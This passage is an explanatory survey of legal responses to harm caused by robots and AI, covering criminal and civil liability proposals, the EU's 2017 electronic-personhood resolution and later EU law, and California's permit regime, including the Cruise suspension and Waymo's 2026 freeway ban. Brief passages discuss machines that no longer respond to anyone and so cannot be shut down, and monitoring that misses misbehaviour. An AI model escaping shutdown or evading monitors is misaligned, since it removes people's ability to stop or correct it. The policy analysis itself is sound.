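Abbott and Sarch reach roughly the same conclusion. They first show that existing law covers many strange cases. Suppose hackers use an AI system to steal money and the system unexpectedly shuts down the electricity grid. The law can already convict a burglar of murder if the homeowner dies of a heart attack from the shock, and lawmakers could write a similar rule for harm caused by the criminal use of AI.

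The rule would not help if nobody set out to commit a crime. Imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material and has it delivered to student housing. The material kills students. The programmers and Harvard both took reasonable care. Nobody intended the deaths or could have foreseen them, and there was no underlying crime, so nobody is criminally liable.

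Convicting the program would fill this gap, but the program would need some form of legal personality. Abbott and Sarch worry that machines would then gradually gain more rights, as American corporations have with free speech and religious belief. Courts would also need a new theory of machine intent and experts to apply it. Ordinary users might come to trust machines too much.

Instead, Abbott and Sarch would have the law name a Responsible Person for each AI system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner or, if there was none, the developer, and as a last resort the user. This person would have to supervise the system and could face criminal penalties for failing to do so. Abbott and Sarch are reluctant to convict someone who has done nothing wrong. They suggest compensating victims from a fund paid for by a tax on AI, similar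 to the American fund for people injured by vaccines, which pays regardless of fault.

They conclude that punishing machines is coherent but unjustified. In 2019, when they reached this view, they knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crime and could still describe all AI as limited to narrow tasks. General-purpose AI agents make the Harvard example much easier to imagine. But more cases like it would strengthen the argument for a Responsible Person at least as much as the argument for convicting software, because only a person can be told to watch the system more closely.

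### Damages, court orders and the "robot death penalty"

A civil court doesn't usually need to find a guilty mind, but its remedies have problems of their own. The main remedies are damages, which compensate the victim, and injunctions, which order someone to do something or stop doing it.

Lemley and Casey think damages are the easier of the two to adapt, because the victim is still a person or a company. Deciding who pays is difficult, because a harmful act might come from the robot's design, its training or the way its owner used it, and a machine that keeps learning blurs these categories. Lemley and Casey want the law to focus less on moral blame and more on making those behind a robot bear the costs it imposes on others. They would still compare the behaviour of people and machines. In most collisions between driverless cars and human drivers at the time, the human ran into the driverless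 car, often because it had done something legal but unexpected, such as coming to a complete stop at an intersection. A company that had to pay for all such crashes would have less reason to invest in safety.

They also suggest judging robots against others of the same type. For example, the law could make the least safe robots pay more, or a regulator could shut down the worst 10% in each category every year. This would require reliable safety records for every model, though no theory of robot guilt. The yearly shutdown would also remove robots from the road even when all of them were safe, because there is always a worst 10%.

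Injunctions are harder because ordering a robot to change means ordering a person to change its code. The most likely defendant is the owner, who may have neither the skill nor the right to change it. The developer may not know how to make the robot forget something it has learned. Even an order that the developer can carry out may have bad side effects. If a court forbids a car ever to hit a pedestrian, the car may give that harm infinite weight and avoid city streets altogether, adding to the traffic on crowded freeways. A program that estimates the risk of reoffending will overstate the risk for women if a court orders it to ignore gender, because men reoffend more often than women.

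Punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, could also make a robot's decisions worse. If a robot already counts every dollar of harm it might cause and its software adds a penalty, it will take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. An extra penalty may still be needed if many violations go undetected. Lemley and Casey compare punishing a robot merely for our own satisfaction to kicking a puppy that can't understand why. They would limit juries' power to impose such punishment.

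Lemley and Casey use the term "robot death penalty" for permanent shutdown, which they raise as a way to stop certain bad behaviour when the usual deterrents fail. They note that the criminal standard of proof is so high because a conviction can take away a person's liberty or life. A robot has neither to lose in the ordinary sense, so a court could reasonably shut one down on weaker evidence. But its owner might lose a lot, and Lemley and Casey warn that changing or disabling robots already in people's homes could be unfair to owners who had no part in the case.

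To carry out a death sentence, someone also has to be able to switch the machine off. Abbott and Sarch observe that this could be difficult for software running on a blockchain, a record spread across many computers that no single party controls. They describe The DAO, an organisation made of software that its creators designed to run beyond their control. It failed soon after its launch because of programming flaws and hacking. A death sentence, like a suspended permit, would have no effect on a machine that no longer responded to anyone.

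### Whether punishment would shield the makers

Another objection is that a company could use a guilty robot to escape blame. In 1979, at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, a robot that moved metal castings struck a worker named Robert Williams on the head and killed him. He was the first person killed by a robot. According to Reason, a jury ordered the manufacturer, Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million. If the robot had been a legal person with a small account of its own, Litton could have argued that the family should sue the robot instead. The same concern arises with electronic personhood, the legal status for robots that the European Parliament raised in 2017.

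Companies can already try something similar by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with little money. Abbott and Sarch note that courts can look past such arrangements and hold the people behind them liable. They also say that if a company owns the AI system, the system's Responsible Person should be an executive, so that the company can't make a junior employee take the blame.

Lima and colleagues propose punishing the robot alongside the people who made and used it. That would stop the robot from taking all the blame. But they also accept that the manufacturer of a completely autonomous robot might bear less liability, which would give companies a reason to describe their robots as more independent than they were.

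### What people want

Lima and colleagues also surveyed 3,315 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read scenarios adapted from real life in which either a person or a machine broke the law. They rated how much responsibility, awareness and punishment to assign to the offender, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

People assigned machines moderate responsibility and punishment but little awareness. The researchers connect this to earlier work on how people judge one another. We first ask who caused the harm and then consider that person's state of mind. A robot can clearly cause harm, so people want some punishment, but less because they don't think the robot was aware of what it was doing.

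The same participants doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deterrence. They also opposed letting machines have assets or physical independence, which a court could then take away. Lima and colleagues use the term "punishment gap" for the mismatch between these views and people's desire to punish machines.

These were early results from a sample that didn't represent the general public. The researchers used "punishment" to cover both civil and criminal liability, so we can't tell from the findings how many people wanted a robot to be condemned and how many wanted somebody to pay compensation. People also often want a response to harm without knowing which response would help.

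Lima and colleagues suggest that punishing machines might help victims move on, but the evidence they cite gives little support to this. It indicates that people let go of their desire for revenge more easily when the wrongdoer is not punished. Perhaps a machine would be different, but this survey did not follow the feelings of actual victims over time.

### Harsher penalties for people who use robots

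More recent work examines people who deliberately use robots to commit crimes. Panattoni's conference draft *Robot-Facilitated Crime* (2025) argues that a robot cannot be a criminal or an accomplice, because criminal responsibility requires consciousness and moral understanding. It instead considers when the law should punish a person more severely for using a robot, as many legal systems do when an offender uses a weapon.

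Panattoni gives several reasons why a robot could make a crime worse. It can let an offender do physical damage from a distance and make the offender harder to identify. It may also make violence easier to commit, because an attacker who doesn't face the victim may feel less empathy. Some criminals already use remote machines. In 2022, Spanish police seized underwater drones built to carry drugs.

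Panattoni's main example of lawmakers responding to crimes committed with AI is a bill proposed in Italy. But Panattoni opposes a higher penalty for every offence that involves a robot, and considers it too early to adopt specific rules because there have been so few real cases. That caution seems right. If a thief uses a delivery robot to carry away a stolen bicycle, the victim is no worse off than if the thief had ridden it. A longer sentence is much better justified when a robot lets one person attack a hundred people at once.

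Even then, a longer sentence does not make offenders easier to catch. If using a robot cuts an offender's chance of being caught from one in ten to one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be ten times as severe to keep the expected punishment the same. That is impossible for serious crimes, because the sentences are already long. Making robots easier to trace to the people who control them would probably deter more crime than longer sentences would.

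Higher penalties also don't reach people who never meant to do harm. Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, considers whether simply exposing the public to a somewhat unpredictable robot could count as criminal negligence. Hörnle thinks treating it as negligence might be reasonable when such robots first reach the market, but prefers strict licensing in the long run. Criminal law isn't well suited to weighing a robot's benefits against its risks, and one country's rules have limited effect on products sold around the world.

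## The European Parliament's 2017 plan for a robot register, kill switches and electronic personhood

The European Parliament approached robots through civil law, which aims mainly to compensate victims. It set out its plan in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017. The resolution changed no law. As a rule, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU legislation, so the Parliament asked it to draft a directive, a law that each member state then writes into its own legal system. According to a Parliament press release, the Commission could refuse if it explained why. The press release gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, but the Parliament's official summary, also titled *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

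The resolution opens with a paragraph on fiction that goes from Frankenstein's monster through Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague to Čapek. A later paragraph is about Asimov's laws, which a footnote gives in full, including the Zeroth Law. The Parliament treated these laws as duties of the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Murphy and Woods had wanted much the same shift of responsibility.

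In an earlier draft, this reading of Asimov would apply only until robots became self-aware, if they ever did. In *Law-abiding robots?* (Robohub, 2016), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg called this a blunder that invited strange news stories. The final text kept the reference to Asimov but dropped the mention of self-aware robots.

### A register, an agency and insurance

The plan covered "smart robots", meaning machines with at least some physical body that take in data from sensors or a network and adapt to their surroundings. They didn't have to be able to learn. Sandberg objected that the draft focused on bodies, when the software that makes a robot autonomous may run in the cloud or in another country.

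The Parliament wanted an EU-wide register for the categories of advanced robots that needed one. One option was to give each robot its own number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up which compensation fund covered it, who had paid into the fund and how much the fund would pay for damaged property. Someone hurt by one of Hong Kong's robot dogs could at least use such an entry to find somebody to claim against.

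A register can't show what a robot did, so the Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records their operations and the logic behind their decisions. After an accident, investigators would have access to the source code.

A new European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence might run the register. Its regulators and outside experts would monitor how different industries used robots, recommend rules and report to the Parliament every year. The agency would be essentially advisory, and the Parliament didn't propose letting it fine companies or take robots off the market.

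The Parliament also proposed compulsory insurance, like that for cars. Car insurance covers drivers' mistakes, but robot insurance would have to cover everyone who might be responsible, from the programmer to the user. A fund would compensate victims when no insurance policy did. The Parliament asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund.

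Such a limit makes robots cheaper to insure but weakens deterrence. Suppose a fault will do €5 million of damage unless the manufacturer spends €2 million to fix it. If the manufacturer's liability is capped at €1 million, it saves money by leaving the fault alone. The Parliament partly limited this problem by insisting that people should not get less compensation merely because a robot, rather than a human, injured them.

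Sandberg thought insurance might encourage safety better than a compensation fund, but he noted that insurers were already worried about many driverless cars failing at the same time. Car insurers can normally assume that their customers won't all crash on the same day, but a bad software update reaches a whole fleet at once.

### Kill switches

The plan mentions kill switches only once, in a model licence for designers at the end. The licence calls for "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives. It doesn't specify who may use the switch, though "opt-out" suggests the user rather than the police. It also doesn't specify whether the switch must work from a distance or what happens to a designer who leaves it out.

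The Parliament considered it essential that people have control over intelligent machines at all times, but it proposed no test of whether they did. It wanted engineers to make robots' actions reversible where possible, so that a user could undo a mistake. Its licence for users forbade them to turn a robot into a weapon.

The ability to switch off a robot can also put people at risk. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament warned that someone might hack or switch off a robotic device inside a patient's body, which could kill the patient.

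### The dispute over electronic personhood

The resolution became famous for the last of its six options for the Commission to study, which was that the most sophisticated robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Victims could sue such a robot and collect from its funds or insurance.

The argument for electronic personhood is that fault rules fail victims when a robot learns from its own experience and does something nobody could have foreseen. The Parliament also thought the EU's 1985 product liability law was too narrow, because victims had to prove a defect and a learning robot might do harm without having a manufacturing defect. Some victims might then have nobody who was liable to compensate them.

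But strict liability would already help most of these victims. The Parliament noted that under this rule a victim only has to show damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. If manufacturers have to pay even for accidents they couldn't foresee, electronic personhood would add little. The draft that Sandberg reviewed made strict liability the rule and reduced other people's responsibility as a robot became more autonomous, but the final version dropped both provisions. It left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk, and it kept responsibility with humans for the time being.

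In April 2018, experts in AI, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) lists 156 signatories from 14 countries, while UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gives 220. The signatories called electronic personhood "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction and sensational news for a distorted view of robots, according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018).

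The signatories rejected every legal model they considered. A robot with the status of a human being would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which they thought would conflict with human rights law. Unlike a company, a robot has no people behind it to represent and direct it. A trust would still need a human trustee. Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor who led the campaign, told Delcker that personhood would erase manufacturers' responsibility. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called it "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility".

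Supporters replied that companies are already legal persons. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, wanted robots to have a personality "like companies have", and added that this wouldn't let a robot marry another robot. Delcker traces the concept to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV gave monasteries a legal personality. Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament behind the report, also denied that she wanted human rights for robots. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) notes that she wanted to start a discussion and didn't claim to have found the best solution.

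The comparison with companies answers the objection about human rights, because a company can owe damages without having a right to marry. It doesn't answer the objection that there are people behind a company. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, adds that supporters overlook the problems of corporate personhood and confuse the question of who should pay with the question of what should count as a person.

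For compensating victims, the money available matters more than whether the robot is legally a person. Suppose a robot has €20,000 in its account and causes an injury that costs €100,000. If the robot is the only defendant, the victim is €80,000 short. Lawmakers could require €100,000 of insurance for every robot, but the insurer could pay whether or not the robot was a person. A register that linked each robot to its insurer would also save the victim from having to work out whom to sue, just as well as personhood might.

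### What became of the plan

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself asked for liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

The EU has no register of individual robots either, although China has begun giving humanoid robots identity numbers. The EU also has not introduced compulsory insurance or a compensation fund specifically for robots, but the idea of a fund survives. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that a federation of consumer groups, at a hearing in the German parliament, asked for a fund if future incidents showed that victims needed one.

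In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the harm. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid concern about over-regulation. Claims against a careless owner or operator therefore still depend mostly on national law.

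The proposals on product liability had more effect. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and keeps liability strict. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

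Strict liability for software deals with much, but not quite all, of the foreseeability problem that led to the proposal for electronic personhood. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has opted out of this defence. The manufacturer of a robot that has learned something dangerous will probably try it. The defence may fail, because a court deciding whether a product is defective must now consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out.

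Not all member states are ready. Germany published its new law on 27 October 2026, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft.

### Safety rules for robots

Liability law mostly takes effect after somebody has been hurt, while safety rules are meant to prevent the injury. Under EU law, most robots are machinery. A 2006 directive requires most machines to have an emergency stop, so simple kill switches were compulsory long before the Parliament's plan.

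The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces that directive in January 2027, goes further. A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely. Manufacturers must also keep each version of safety software uploaded to a machine traceable for five years after the upload.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains the duties closest to the rest of the 2017 plan. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can oversee them and halt them with a stop button or something similar. The systems must automatically log events, roughly as the Parliament wanted its black box to do. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

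The machinery rules do not yet impose any of these three duties on robot manufacturers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also moved machinery into the part of the AI Act that covers cars and aircraft, where very little of the Act applies directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, because the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

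Those requirements will cover AI that has a safety function in a robot, such as preventing collisions. They won't cover AI that only makes the robot more convenient, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

The main dates, as they stood on 5 December 2026, are:

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act's bans on certain harmful uses of AI | Most since 2 February 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products reaching the market from 9 December 2026 |
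| Machinery Regulation | From January 2027 |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as some biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| Equivalent duties for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

The move also affects who enforces the law. The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, a part of the Commission and the closest equivalent to the agency the Parliament wanted. For the AI systems it supervises, the office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and impose fines. A company may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. But these powers come from a part of the AI Act that doesn't apply to high-risk AI in machinery, so national authorities remain in charge of most robots.

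### A home robot injures a visitor

Suppose a family in Germany buys a new model of household robot in February 2027. In June the manufacturer sends out an update that makes the robot move faster. The next day it knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist and has €30,000 in lost wages and medical costs.

The manufacturer would normally have to pay. The directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, so the visitor can claim without having bought the robot. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the visitor can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* lists the company that stored and shipped the robot next, and the distributor last. Legal 500 adds that a distributor typically becomes liable if it fails to identify a supplier or another responsible company in the EU within a month.

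The visitor must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The injury is easy to prove, but the defect is harder because the evidence is in the manufacturer's records. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for the update. WH Partners' *Defective By Design* (2026) explains that the court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, though the manufacturer can try to disprove the defect.

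German courts can also demand evidence from suppliers and product safety authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a supplier or authority refuses, however, the court doesn't presume a defect.

Under the 1985 law, the manufacturer could have argued that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. The manufacturer would be no less liable if a hacker had exploited a weakness in a defective robot. The family might also have to pay, under a separate claim in German law, if it had been careless, for example by ignoring a warning to keep the robot away from visitors.

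The visitor's position would be worse if the family had bought the same robot in November 2026, because the 1985 law would normally still apply. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. The visitor would have to argue that making the robot faster was a substantial modification. The same problem could arise with any robot already in a European home.

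Easier proof also gives the manufacturer more reason to withdraw the update from its other robots. Suppose the update will injure 20 people, each losing €30,000, and withdrawing it would cost €200,000. If all 20 can prove their claims, the manufacturer would have to pay €600,000 and should withdraw the update. If only one in four can, it expects to pay €150,000 and would save money by doing nothing.

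The market surveillance authority, rather than the court that compensates the visitor, handles any recall of the other robots. This public body checks whether products on sale are safe, and in Germany it is usually an office of one of the 16 federal states. It can order the manufacturer to correct the fault, stop selling the robot or recall those already sold. It may first hear of the accident from the manufacturer, because general product safety rules already require manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product kills or seriously harms someone.

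The quickest remedy would probably be another update, which could reach most of the robots within hours, but not any that their owners had disconnected from the internet. The manufacturer would have to find those owners, some of whom might have bought their robots second-hand. A register like the one the Parliament proposed in 2017 could help if it recorded changes of ownership.

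## California's driverless cars: notices, permits and the 2026 freeway ban on Waymo

California controls driverless cars mainly through permits. A company needs one from the DMV before its cars can use public roads. It also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), for example, approves Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle that the DMV had already allowed. Either agency can stop a service without going to court.

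### What a company must show

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a person behind the wheel, testing without one, and deployment, meaning regular service. A California State Assembly analysis counts 36 companies that may test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six that have received permission to test without one. It describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

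California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the current rules. Before deploying a driverless car, a company must test it for 50,000 miles without a driver, in the conditions where the company plans to operate. The company must define those conditions, such as road types and weather, and certify that the car can't drive itself outside them. It must also submit a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that the car is safe and covers risks from software faults to hacking. The application costs $3,275, and the permit has no expiry date.

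The company must certify that it designed the car to obey traffic law, except when breaking a rule makes someone safer. The exception is sensible, since a car should be able to cross a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. But it also means that after a violation, the company can argue that the car broke the rule for safety.

While a driverless car is on the road, the company must continuously monitor its condition and its communication link. The rule doesn't require a person to watch each trip, so this isn't quite close monitoring. Monitoring software can report that a car is working normally even as the car drives somewhere it shouldn't.

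Nearly all the evidence in this system comes from the company, which signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the safety case, but it has few ways of its own to find out what a car did, and this became a serious problem in October 2023.

### The Cruise suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. It braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

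Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended at the first stop and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

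Cruise insisted that it had shown regulators the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full version, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

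Regulators and prosecutors were slow to penalize Cruise. In 2024 the CPUC fined it $112,500, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, obtained $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

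Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. The company stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned the following month. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the suspension wasn't the only reason. Still, a $2.1 million fine probably wouldn't have had a similar effect.

The DMV acted within two weeks of getting the full video. Until then it had been judging the crash without the most important evidence, and it learned of the missing footage only because someone at another agency mentioned it.

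The current rules don't entirely prevent a repeat. Every car must carry a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must preserve the data for three years. The rules set no minimum for the time afterwards, which is when the Cruise taxi dragged the woman. The DMV can demand any other footage the company has, but it has to know there is something to ask for. It can also suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information.

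### A ticket with no fine

Assembly Bill 1777, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024, was meant for more ordinary offences. On 28 April 2026, the DMV announced the rules that put it into effect. Since 1 July, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of AV noncompliance, in effect to the manufacturer.

Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* requires a notice to state the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate. The officer also has to confirm that the car was driving itself. Under the statute and the rules, police officers issue the notices, although SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) and Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) both reported that the DMV would.

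When an officer pulls over a driverless taxi for running a red light, the officer leaves a notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company has 72 hours after receiving the notice to send it to the DMV. If the officer thinks the car might have hurt someone, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours.

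After a traffic stop, the DMV hears about the violation from the company that committed it. The rules require the officer to send the department a copy of the notice only when there was no stop, for example because the car drove on. Given what happened with Cruise, it would be safer to have the officer send a copy every time. A company that hides a notice takes a big risk, since the officer also knows about it and the DMV could suspend its permit, but the department shouldn't need to rely on that when sending a second copy would take almost no effort.

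A notice carries no fine and is not a traditional ticket, SFist noted of AB 1777, although many headlines said there would be tickets. Under the law, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute whether the violation happened.

The DMV reviews each notice and investigates if necessary. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told the Los Angeles Times that notices go to the manufacturer because the company is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. Phil Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large technology company. He thinks a record of violations could matter more, because the DMV can act on a pattern.

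That depends on police seeing enough violations to reveal a pattern. An officer must observe the offence, so a resident who films a taxi running a red light can't start the process. But the resident can report it publicly, including online, which may be more useful because a credible report allows the DMV to send the company a Preliminary Information Notice. The company may then have to identify every incident of the same type and supply video, coordinates and the software version.

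A regulator who can make the company search its own records might learn about most of the violations that police never see, which could make up for much of the shortage of patrols. The search depends on the company's honesty and on whether its software recognised the violations, but the DMV can check the results against incidents that police and the public report.

Companies must report their mileage every quarter, so the DMV will also be able to compare their notices per mile. If one company gets 30 notices over 10 million miles and another gets 10 over 1 million, the second has fewer notices but more than three times the rate. Even this comparison could mislead if the second company's cars spend more time in heavily policed areas.

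### Thirty seconds and two minutes

The rules also address complaints from fire and police departments. In December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections while they waited for remote workers to confirm what to do. The San Francisco Fire Department had repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency scenes, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

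Companies must now staff an emergency telephone line whenever their cars are on the road and answer it within 30 seconds. An officer beside a car must be able to reach a remote worker just as quickly through the car's speaker and microphone. The remote worker must know what is happening around the car and be able to immobilise it, move it as the officer directs or let the officer move it.

Emergency officials can also order cars to stay out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. According to some reports, the cars must clear the area within two minutes, but the rule sets no deadline for them to leave, and a car stuck behind a fire engine might not be able to.

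The rules don't require cars to have an override system that lets police control them directly. If a car has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it to stop or move the car, and the company must train them to do so. Without one, an officer depends on a remote worker at the company. That is probably good enough for a taxi blocking a street, but less so on a freeway, where a car going 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in the 30 seconds the company has to answer the phone.

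### Restricting, suspending and revoking permits

When a company fails to correct a problem, the DMV can reduce the number of cars it operates, or the hours or area in which they operate. It can also ban them from driving on certain types of road or in certain weather, require a test driver in each car, or suspend or revoke the company's permit.

Normally the DMV must give 30 days' written notice. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", and in several other situations, including when a car's self-driving system is under an open federal recall. A company that receives an immediate order has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime.

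A restriction stays in place until the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem and the DMV is satisfied. The DMV must then lift it. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, whereas in a criminal court it would be on the prosecutors.

The narrower restrictions are useful because removing every car would be a heavy penalty for a fault that appears only in certain places. Their most important use so far was in November 2026.

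### Construction zones and the June recall

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The California DMV expanded Waymo's permit at about the same time. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported that the company could now operate throughout the Bay Area and in nearly all of Southern California.

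The freeway problems began in Arizona, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Cars did the same five more times on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some changes.

On 18 May seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second explanation is a bit like Speedy's trouble on Mercury, in that one rule outweighed another when it shouldn't have.

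*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, from CBS News, includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride that month. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance before the car sped up. He told his fiancée they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

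Waymo's committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again. On 8 June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to help them recognise construction zones more reliably, give the zones more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so remote workers could help more if a car entered a construction zone.

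All the affected cars that could drive without a person had the update by 29 June. Sources differ on when they returned to freeways. According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, while *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives late July. The cars may have returned gradually, with public service resuming later.

Within six weeks of the Bay Area incidents, Waymo had identified what it thought was the cause and changed the behaviour of nearly 3,900 cars. This was fairly impressive engineering management, but the repair didn't work well enough.

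### The November incidents and the freeway ban

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

The DMV based its order on two events. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Groveman confirmed both dates to the Associated Press. Rivers adds that the car on I-280 briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it there too.

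The second event became famous because somebody filmed it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. A remote stop would have been much safer for the officer and any passenger.

On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in California. It found that the cars posed an imminent hazard to public safety because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day, although California had no power to make it do so. The DMV's order became public on 17 November.

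Before the order, the earlier restrictions and the June software update had failed to keep the cars out of construction zones. Groveman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents in May.

To end the ban, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will review the evidence and keep the ban if it finds remaining problems. Meanwhile, Waymo's taxis can use ordinary streets, and the company is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

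On 19 November Waymo filed two more federal recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent one. Because this recall was open, the DMV's rules allowed it to suspend Waymo's permit for every car the recall covered, including on city streets, but the DMV banned the cars only from freeways.

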